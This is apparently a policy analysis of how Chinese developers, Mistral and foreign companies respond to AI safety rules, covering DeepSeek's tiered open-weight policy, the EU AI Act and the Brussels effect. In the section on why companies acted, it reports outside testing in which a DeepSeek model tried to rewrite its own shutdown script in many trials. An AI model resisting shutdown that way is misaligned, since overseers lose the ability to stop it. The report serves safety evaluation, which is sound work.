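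The count is good evidence that these companies publish little, but it is almost no evidence of how much they test. They could have run tests privately, as the China Economic Review notes. Any of the models that powered a public chatbot in China after August 2023 should have gone through a security assessment, and the results would have gone to the CAC.

Counting every release may also make the record look worse than it is. The companies averaged about 95 releases each in less than six years, so many must have been smaller versions, updates or specialised variants. If a company published a thorough report on its flagship model but none on nine small variants, SemiAnalysis would record a disclosure rate of 10%, even though the company had reported on the model most likely to be dangerous. The period also starts in 2021, before safety reports were common anywhere. It would be fairer to count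 only each company's most capable model in 2026, especially if American models were included for comparison.

The AI Safety Index covers three of the nine companies and reaches a harsher conclusion. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. It calls leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity" and urges all three to do their own safety research.

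The domain grades fit that reading. All three companies scored best in current harms or information sharing and received an F in both risk assessment and existential safety. Chinese law pressures developers to control harmful content, while no binding rule requires them to publish tests of whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, or plans for controlling superhuman AI. But a company that tested for these dangers and reported the results only to the state would also score poorly in risk assessment.

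The reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. They also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. As in the United States, the companies differed even though they were under the same national rules.

### New measures in late 2026

The Index's evidence ended in June and the SemiAnalysis count in mid-September. Both therefore missed a burst of activity that autumn.

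Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 24 October and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

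About a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering software vulnerabilities. The stated reason was the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The proposal was still open for public comment when Moonshot made its announcement.

A week was too short for the draft to have prompted Moonshot's decision, because the company had to filter the data before training the model and also needed an unfiltered version for comparison. If the export controls influenced Moonshot, it must have expected them well before the government published them. Moonshot said it made the decision because it did not want its open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability further.

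It is also unclear how much the change would reduce Moonshot's exposure. A model that scores 81% on a test of finding and exploiting flaws might still count as a vulnerability-discovery tool. Much would depend on whether the final rules cover general-purpose models and treat publishing weights online as an export.

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, describes different steps taken by other companies. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of severe risks, and was the first major Chinese AI company to do so. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Zhipu (Z.ai) did security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

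Tencent's card is the easiest of these measures to attribute to concern for safety or reputation, since it gives outsiders something to check and brings in no revenue. Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed is harder to interpret, because it limits misuse but also prevents competitors from offering that model more cheaply.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December, Hangzhou-based DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek had failed the Index partly because it had no safety framework, and the summary provides at least an outline of one.

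DeepSeek's policy treats open weights separately from its website and paid API. The company can filter requests and suspend users on its own service, but those protections do not come with a downloaded model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will therefore test candidates for open release without those protections. Approval for the hosted service will not count as approval to release the weights.

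In each of the four risk areas, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out the resulting tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
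| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines |

The logic is that a new model adds little danger if anyone can already download one that is just as capable. But the standard shifts as other developers release models. For example, if the best open-weight model scored 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scored 80, a DeepSeek model that scored 70 would be in L2. If another company then released an open-weight model that scored 75, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. If several developers adopted this rule, each release could loosen the conditions for the next.

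Whether DeepSeek publishes its most capable models depends on how it defines its red lines and how wide a margin it considers sufficient. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. Future model cards must also state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the model.

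DeepSeek plans to test what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Testing what a model tends to do is important because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. But the financial journalist 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. In California, the attorney general could sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, but nothing in the Interim Measures makes DeepSeek's policy enforceable in that way.

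### European and Chinese influences on the policy

DeepSeek's four risk areas are almost identical to those in the EU's Code of Practice. They also resemble those in a framework that Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025, the laboratory used the framework's first version to assess about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, observed that the study's priorities and findings were much like those of Western laboratories.

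| DeepSeek, 2026 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Shanghai study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion |

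DeepSeek's policy has a more direct link to a Chinese framework than to European law, so this overlap does not prove that European law influenced it. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to the red lines in the second version of the Concordia–Shanghai framework. Like the Shanghai study, it also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the European code includes.

Some of the vocabulary in DeepSeek's policy resembles that of the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek notes that people call these dangers either systemic or frontier risks, and chooses "systemic" (IT之家, *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, 2026). It links them to a model's "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, and the AI Act likewise defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. Whoever wrote the policy may well have read the European rules, but similar wording does not show that DeepSeek wrote it to comply with them.

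### Why the companies acted

Domestic rules probably shaped part of DeepSeek's policy directly. Since December 2023, China has required organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a science and technology ethics committee with a chair and at least seven members. DeepSeek's new committee has almost the same name, at least seven members, a chair and two vice-chairs. The three tiers have no equally obvious legal model.

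Officials had also given companies reason to expect stricter rules. Besides Framework 3.0 and the draft export controls, they announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, Thorbecke reports. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slower development. A company that expected new rules would still have had good reason to prepare a policy early, while it could choose its own terms.

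Foreign markets give Chinese companies another reason to reassure people about severe risks. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes growing adoption of Chinese models around the world, including in the United States. DeepSeek's strictest conditions apply to open weights, which people abroad can download and run. However, a policy on weapons and loss of control does little to address the main foreign complaint against the company, which is about how it handles data. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that governments such as Italy's and Australia's restricted its app for that reason.

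Rising capability explains the timing better. DeepSeek attributes its policy to rapid gains in capability, and the policy's tiers matter only to a company that expects to match or surpass the best open-weight models. Moonshot's choice in October was also harder than it would have been with a weaker model. Still, rising capability better explains why a company would take precautions than why it would announce them.

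Outside tests may have influenced DeepSeek's decision to publish. About a week before the announcement, Concordia AI found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. The result strengthens the case for testing open-weight models without filters. DeepSeek is unlikely to have written a 12-page summary and set up a committee in one week, so the result could have sped up publication but probably did not start the work. The SemiAnalysis count in October had already given companies a reason to publish test results they might otherwise have kept private.

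The role of US–China talks is harder to establish. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither government explained what those would be. Moonshot acted almost four weeks before the meeting, although Hall noted in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the two leaders had been expected since September to discuss AI safety. At most, the talks made it more useful for Chinese companies to look responsible.

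Expected domestic regulation and more capable models together are the most convincing explanation for the companies' choices. They account for DeepSeek's focus on future models and for Moonshot's attention to hacking, which the government was also preparing to restrict. Foreign demand probably added to the pressure, but the evidence for its influence is more circumstantial. The companies' responses varied widely, from Tencent's long public report to Moonshot's reduced hacking performance, so none of these pressures dictated a particular one.

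## European developers: strict law and the case of Mistral

The EU's AI Act goes further on severe risks than California's SB 53, which holds developers to promises they write themselves, or China's binding rules, which mostly concern what chatbots produce. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to test for and reduce such risks, whatever they have promised. Yet the best-known European developer, Paris-based Mistral, finished last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index and had no published safety framework.

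The way the Act works explains much of the missing paperwork, but not Mistral's poor results when outsiders tested its models.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". According to the extracts in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release or use.

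The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities (*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, 2026). It can adjust the threshold as technology changes, according to a guide by the compliance company Dastra.

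The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Code of Practice supplies it. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Other providers must show compliance another way.

| | Every general-purpose model | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
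| Usual trigger | About 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training content | Also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Chapters of the Code | Transparency; Copyright | Also Safety and Security |
| What the public sees | The summary of training content | Also summaries of the framework and model report, but only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

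The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the lower trigger. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and limits on acceptable risk. By the time they release a model, signatories must also give a report on it to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the chapter, compares these reports to system cards.

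Some commitments concern how the company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is effective. The provider must then give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Publishing a list of tests would not be enough to satisfy this commitment.

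The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and a template for the training summary on 24 July, nine days before the duties began (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2025). It gained enforcement powers over new models on 2 August 2026 and will gain them over models already on the market a year later (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so small companies face the largest fines relative to their size. A provider with an annual turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of that amount.

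Even with these powers, the Office depends on companies' own judgements. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

### Mistral's record

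Mistral signed all three chapters of the Code. Its signature on the safety chapter has practical effect only if the company provides a model with systemic risk.

Mistral received an F in five of the Index's six domains and a D- in the sixth, information sharing. The Future of Life Institute gave it some credit for signing safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic. The Institute also wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks from frontier models.

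Stanford CRFM (2025) had already found Mistral secretive when it compared the transparency of 13 developers. Mistral was the only European company among them. Seven companies submitted their own reports, but the Stanford team had to write Mistral's. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the model Mistral Medium 3 a score of zero on indicators for data sources, data size and training compute. Mistral's stated policy was not to communicate about its training datasets.

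Medium 3 came out before the AI Act's duties began, so those zeros are not evidence of a breach. Developers must now publish a training summary for new models of any size. NVIDIA's model page, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the training data for the later Large 3 as undisclosed, but Mistral may have published its summary elsewhere.

Mistral has published more since the Index. In August it released a small safety classifier, which checks text and images against rules the customer writes in ordinary language. In October it launched Large 4, its most capable model, and released the weights at the end of the month. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

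Mistral announced on 6 October that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were testing Large 4 before the release of the weights. They had a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, which is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could do after removing the safeguards. But in the same announcement, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It set that date before the tests were finished, so it probably did not expect them to stop the release.

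Mistral later reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in three public sets of test prompts, the highest rate among the open models it compared. However, anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework since the Index, so outsiders still do not know what test result would make it withhold a model.

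### Are its models below the threshold?

If none of Mistral's models crossed 10^25 operations, the Act would not require it to have a safety framework. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that two of them did, but rates both estimates as low-precision.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | Too close to call | August 2027 |
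| Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | Probably | August 2027 |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Not disclosed | Unclear | August 2026 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Not disclosed | Quite possibly | Release |

The compute estimate for Large 2 relies partly on its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI checked that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. An overestimate of that size would put Large 2 at 0.95 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

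For the newer models, a common approximation gives a rough idea of what it would take to cross the line:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the word fragments a language model processes, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens. Large 3, which Mistral says has 41 billion active parameters, would need about 41 trillion. Those are very large training sets, though within reach of a leading developer.

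The hardware used for Large 4 also suggests that its training exceeded 10^25 operations. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum, together they would reach 10^25 in about 30 days. Mistral has not said how long training took, but a month would be short for a flagship model.

The threshold therefore gives Mistral a reasonable defence for the period the Index covered. The two older models do not have to comply until August 2027. Of Mistral's large models, only Large 3 could have required the company to have a framework by June 2026, and it may have fallen below the threshold.

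The defence is only a legal one. American companies published frameworks before any law required them, and Mistral itself pledged to publish one, along with other developers, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The defence is also weaker for Large 4, because the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities even if its compute is below the threshold, and Mistral says Large 4 ranked among the world's top five models on an independent cybersecurity index.

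### Timing and confidentiality

The Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. Mistral could not yet be fined under them, though it could expect that to change.

The American companies faced the same European date, and all five had published frameworks. One difference is that Mistral is almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. At the rate estimated above, the processors that trained Large 4 would need about ten months to reach that threshold.

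California has a stricter rule on publication than the EU, even though the EU's law is stricter on paper. A company covered only by the AI Act can usually give its framework to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, drafted a template for frameworks under the Code with separate sections for record keeping and public documentation (METR, 2025).

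Mistral could therefore have a detailed framework that only the AI Office has seen. If so, the Index would have given Mistral much the same grade for its framework as a company that had written none, as with the Chinese companies that report to their regulator.

But Mistral did not reply to the Institute's survey, where it could have described confidential work. Secrecy also cannot explain its F in current harms, where reviewers used outside benchmarks and found that Mistral performed much worse than most competitors.

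Earlier tests also pointed to this weakness. Davies (2025) reported that an American AI security company had tested two Mistral models that handle text and images. The models gave detailed suggestions for persuading a minor to meet for sexual activities and for modifying the nerve agent VX to last longer in the environment. Filing a framework in Brussels would not have changed those answers unless Mistral had also changed the models.

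### Mistral's reply: open weights

Mistral says the Index penalises open models. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that businesses using its models decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also risky, and that open models under independent scrutiny check those companies' power.

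This point has some merit. One of the 37 indicators measures whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. A bank that runs Mistral's model on its own computers may also have good controls that would not count toward Mistral's score on any index. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the company gives business customers systems for monitoring their AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*).

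Most of the indicators do not concern open weights, however. Mistral could publish a whistleblower policy or answer a survey without closing its models. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open weights, and all three scored higher than Mistral. DeepSeek has since published a policy on when to release model weights.

The argument also covers only customers who want to be safe, since a criminal who downloads the same weights will not add the filters that a bank would. The AI Act therefore leaves the duties for systemic risk with the provider, whether or not its model is open.

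### Size and political support

Mistral is much smaller than the leading American companies, with a valuation of €6 billion in May 2025, when Davies wrote about it. Safety work has fixed costs, since a small company needs much the same dangerous-capability tests as a large one but has less revenue to pay for them. This could explain why Mistral has published little safety research or has fewer outside evaluators. It is a poor explanation for not writing a framework, which costs very little compared with training a trillion-parameter model.

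Mistral's leaders also have different priorities. Mensch told CNBC in September that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors. Mistral had no plans to slow down and was raising money to train larger models. In its policy paper, Mistral calls for simpler regulation and more investment in European AI. These statements suggest that Mistral's thin public record is at least partly a choice.

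Political support might make that choice safer. Mistral has contracts with the French government, and its supporters promote it as France's answer to OpenAI. If the company thinks the EU would hesitate to punish its own leading developer, the probabilities in its exposure formula are lower than one would expect from the statute alone.

There is little direct evidence that regulators favour Mistral. The Commission, not France, enforces these rules, and it could not fine any provider before August 2026. It also let the duties begin on schedule in 2025, although more than 40 large European companies had asked it to "stop the clock", according to Mondaq. Clearer evidence of favouritism would be the AI Office penalising a foreign company for a failing it had tolerated at Mistral, but the Commission has not had its powers long enough for such a pattern to emerge.

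### Other European developers

No other European company is a good comparison for Mistral. Germany's Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, Italy's Almawave, and France's LINAGORA and Pleias have all signed the Code, but Mistral was the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, from around mid-2025, of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators, and Epoch AI found no image model that large.

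These companies may lack safety frameworks only because the law does not require them. The Index and Stanford's transparency comparison each included only one EU company, Mistral. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and the UK is outside the EU. Mistral may be the only European frontier developer, so this evidence cannot show whether it is typical.

Mistral's case shows that being based under strict law does not guarantee a good public safety record. It is much weaker evidence that the law has no effect, since Mistral's record might have been even thinner without it. Large 4 will be a better test, because Mistral released it after enforcement began. If the model is above the threshold, the AI Office can demand Mistral's framework and model report, and can fine the company if they do not exist.

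## How a market's rules reach developers based elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic have to follow the EU's AI Act when they offer models in Europe, just as Mistral does. But Europe is only one of their markets. They can leave it, offer a different product there, or apply European rules to everything they sell.

### How the Act reaches foreign companies

The EU AI Act applies to a foreign company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company does this when it first makes a model available there in the course of business, even for free. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include providing a model through an API, a cloud service, a mobile app, a website chatbot or a public repository. A Chinese company could therefore come under the Act by uploading model weights, even if it has no European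 office.

The Act reaches further for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models, because it also covers a foreign provider if people in the EU use the system's output. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises American model providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts.

A developer with no assets in Europe might get away with ignoring a fine. It would still depend on app stores, cloud companies and business customers that do have European operations and must obey European regulators. A foreign developer has four main options:

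| Response | When it is cheapest |
|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | Two versions would cost a lot to maintain, or customers elsewhere also want the safety measure |
| Comply only in the EU | The measure is easy to confine to one region and would reduce sales elsewhere |
| Delay or withdraw | EU revenue is small compared with the cost of complying, or the rules may soon become clearer |
| Refuse and contest | The company expects weak enforcement, a win in court or support from its own government |

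### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules can become a global default through the market. A multinational company changes its product to satisfy the EU, then sells that version everywhere because one version is cheaper than two. No other government has to pass a similar law, although some may do so later.

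Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen:

| Condition | What it means | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | The market is too valuable to abandon | The EU had at least 15% of the world AI market in 2022, by one estimate |
| Regulatory capacity | Regulators have the skill and power to enforce the rules | The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026 |
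| Strict standards | The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | True for managing severe risks, but California demands more publication |
| Inelastic targets | The people or products under regulation cannot easily move away | Consumers will not emigrate to get a better chatbot, but companies can delay launches |
| Non-divisibility | One standard is cheaper than several | Depends on the safety measure |

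The market estimate comes from Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies a revised version of these conditions to a draft of the AI Act. They argue that the effect requires a global industry as well as a large market. For example, the EU's chemical rules changed products around the world, but its rules for metals did not, because few metal companies sold across regions. They also think the effect is stronger in an industry with a few large companies, which can all adopt the strict standard without any gaining an advantage over the others. Frontier AI is a global industry dominated by a few large companies.

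Most of the conditions hold at least partly for frontier AI, so a great deal depends on the last one. Siegmann and Anderljung express it as a comparison of profits, which simplifies to:

**Comply everywhere if D + K > P₁ − P₂**

Here *D* is the cost of maintaining a second version for the rest of the world, and *K* is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' rules. *P₁* is what the company would earn outside the EU from the second version, and *P₂* is what it would earn there from the European version, both after variable compliance costs.

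Suppose a developer would earn €1 billion outside the EU from an unrestricted model and €970 million from one that meets a European safety rule. If it can meet the rule only by changing the training data, a second version means a second training run, at a cost of perhaps €200 million. It would do better to accept the €30 million loss and sell the safer model everywhere. If it can meet the rule with a filter that costs €2 million a year to run separately for European users, it will do better to leave the filter off elsewhere. (The example sets *K* at zero.)

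### Which safety measures can stay in one region

Siegmann and Anderljung call the point where two versions separate a "fork". An early fork, such as a change to the training data, forces the company to duplicate most of its work. A late fork can require almost no extra work. For instance, after driver-assistance rules changed in Europe, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do there, without changing its cars elsewhere.

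The same reasoning sorts the safety measures of an AI developer:

| Measure | Can a developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Only by training a second model |
| Securing model weights against theft | Hardly, since a thief could steal the same weights from a computer anywhere |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |
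| Risk-management staff and procedures | Possible, but most of the cost is in setting them up |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Yes, by fine-tuning a separate version |
| Filtering requests and answers | Easily, on the developer's own service |
| Age checks, privacy notices and AI labels | Easily |
| Reports to a regulator | Easily |

The measures against the most severe risks are mostly in the upper half of the table. This is encouraging for people outside Europe, because when the EU requires a developer to test a model, the developer learns just as much about the copy it sells in Brazil.

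A test does not make a model safer by itself, though. If it shows that the model can help design a pathogen, that finding applies wherever the model is sold, but the developer still has to decide what to do. It could withhold the model from Europe or add filters only there.

Open weights are an exception to much of this. A company can refuse to license a downloadable model to Europeans, but it cannot attach a filter that works only in Europe, because users can remove it. A lasting safeguard has to be built into the model itself, so it applies to users everywhere.

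Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to reach some general-purpose models, particularly if the final law required changes to their initial training. They also expected companies to apply new risk-management systems worldwide. American developers do each use one safety framework for all their markets, but European law did not create those frameworks, since several are older than the Code of Practice.

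It is also hard to tell whether EU rules influenced laws elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU-style rules were more likely to spread to California than to the US federal government, and California passed SB 53 two months after the EU published the Code. SB 53 and the Code both rely on safety frameworks, but both sets of drafters could have taken the idea from the companies.

### Evidence from privacy law and car emissions

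Privacy law gives a rough measure of how often companies extend European rules to people they don't cover. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Europeans the right to have their personal data erased and the right to transfer it to another service. A 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, found that 58% of popular websites offered both rights to people in the United States.

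That is a large share, since a website can easily offer a right to some users and not others. The figure probably overstates the EU's influence, because California had passed its own privacy law in 2018 and companies were preparing for it. The remaining 42% of sites offered Americans only one of the rights or neither, so many companies did not give everyone the European version even under a strict law with large fines.

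For cars, Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2012 study by Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, which found that countries with more multinational companies and more imports were more likely to have strict emission standards. The finding is about governments rather than companies, and it is a correlation, which could arise because richer countries attract more trade and also want cleaner air. Still, it fits the idea that companies selling in strict markets carry their standards with them. Cars also resemble AI models in one important way, because designing a second engine, like developing a second model, is expensive.

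### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code gives developers a choice in how they comply with the AI Act, but compliance itself is mandatory. Signing the Code can still reduce a company's exposure. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission also promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty.

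The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index are not on the list.

| Company | Signed | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All chapters | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | All chapters | 2.28 |
| Google | All chapters | 2.01 (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | None | 1.32 |
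| Z.ai | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | None | 0.87 (Alibaba Cloud) |
| xAI | Safety and security only | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.47 |
| Mistral | All chapters | 0.33 |

Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its public safety record. Mistral ranked last despite signing every chapter, and Meta ranked fourth without signing any. The three top-ranked companies did sign, but they already had frameworks and dangerous-capability tests, so they needed fewer new measures to meet the safety chapter than most companies would.

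Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. If the Code did go far beyond the Act, Meta could save money by meeting only the Act's requirements, though it would have to work out for itself what those were. Meta also had some political support for refusing, since the US administration, according to Bertuzzi, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

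xAI objected to different parts. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it accepted that the Code promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. A company that trains on huge amounts of text and images from the internet has an obvious commercial reason to resist copyright rules. Google signed in full but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

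It is harder to tell why the Chinese companies have not signed. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not, but gives no reasons. They may earn too little in Europe to care, or prefer not to give a foreign regulator detailed information about their models. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy that covers much the same dangers as the Code, so a company can adopt some of the Code's content without accepting the supervision that comes with signing.

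### Late and reduced products

Some companies have responded to European law by releasing products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the US and UK in March 2023. In June it postponed the EU launch after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received enough information. Bard reached the EU in July, with more information and controls for users. Google therefore had about four months of feedback from users in other countries before it had to satisfy the Irish regulator.

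When Meta released Llama 3.2 with open weights in September 2024, it licensed the text-only versions to individuals living in the EU and companies based there, but not the versions that could process images. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators over training models on Europeans' posts. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 contained a similar restriction.

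Such a licence works much like the contract terms that Weil recommends. It can reduce Meta's legal exposure without changing the model, and anyone determined to misuse the weights could download a copy from elsewhere. Europeans may gain some protection when a company delays a product to fix it, but they gain very little when the company only excludes them in its licence terms.

A late launch can have causes other than regulation. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to EU consumers in May 2024, ten months after the US and UK. Legal work may have been one reason, but a young company also needs time to set up payments, support and enough computing power. These launch dates are not evidence that European law made a model less dangerous.

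### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against both OpenAI and DeepSeek, with very different results. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, told people too little about the collection, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April.

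OpenAI's changes varied in geographic reach. It asked Italian users to confirm their age and gave people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Three days before returning to Italy, it gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may already have been planning that setting, but the timing suggests that the dispute with the Garante at least made it more urgent.

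The Garante had questioned whether the training was legal, but none of these changes required OpenAI to retrain the model. OpenAI got ChatGPT back online with notices, forms and settings, which are easy to add and to confine to one region. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal and that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected. The company initially replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing the inquiry, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores.

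OpenAI had more to lose than DeepSeek from losing access to the Italian market. It was selling subscriptions and needed the trust of other European regulators, several of which were considering their own investigations. DeepSeek had little to lose because it gave its chatbot away and had published its weights, so Italians could still use its models through other companies.

DeepSeek did later make concessions to another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings, again a change to the product's presentation rather than to how the model worked.

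### Grok's regional limits

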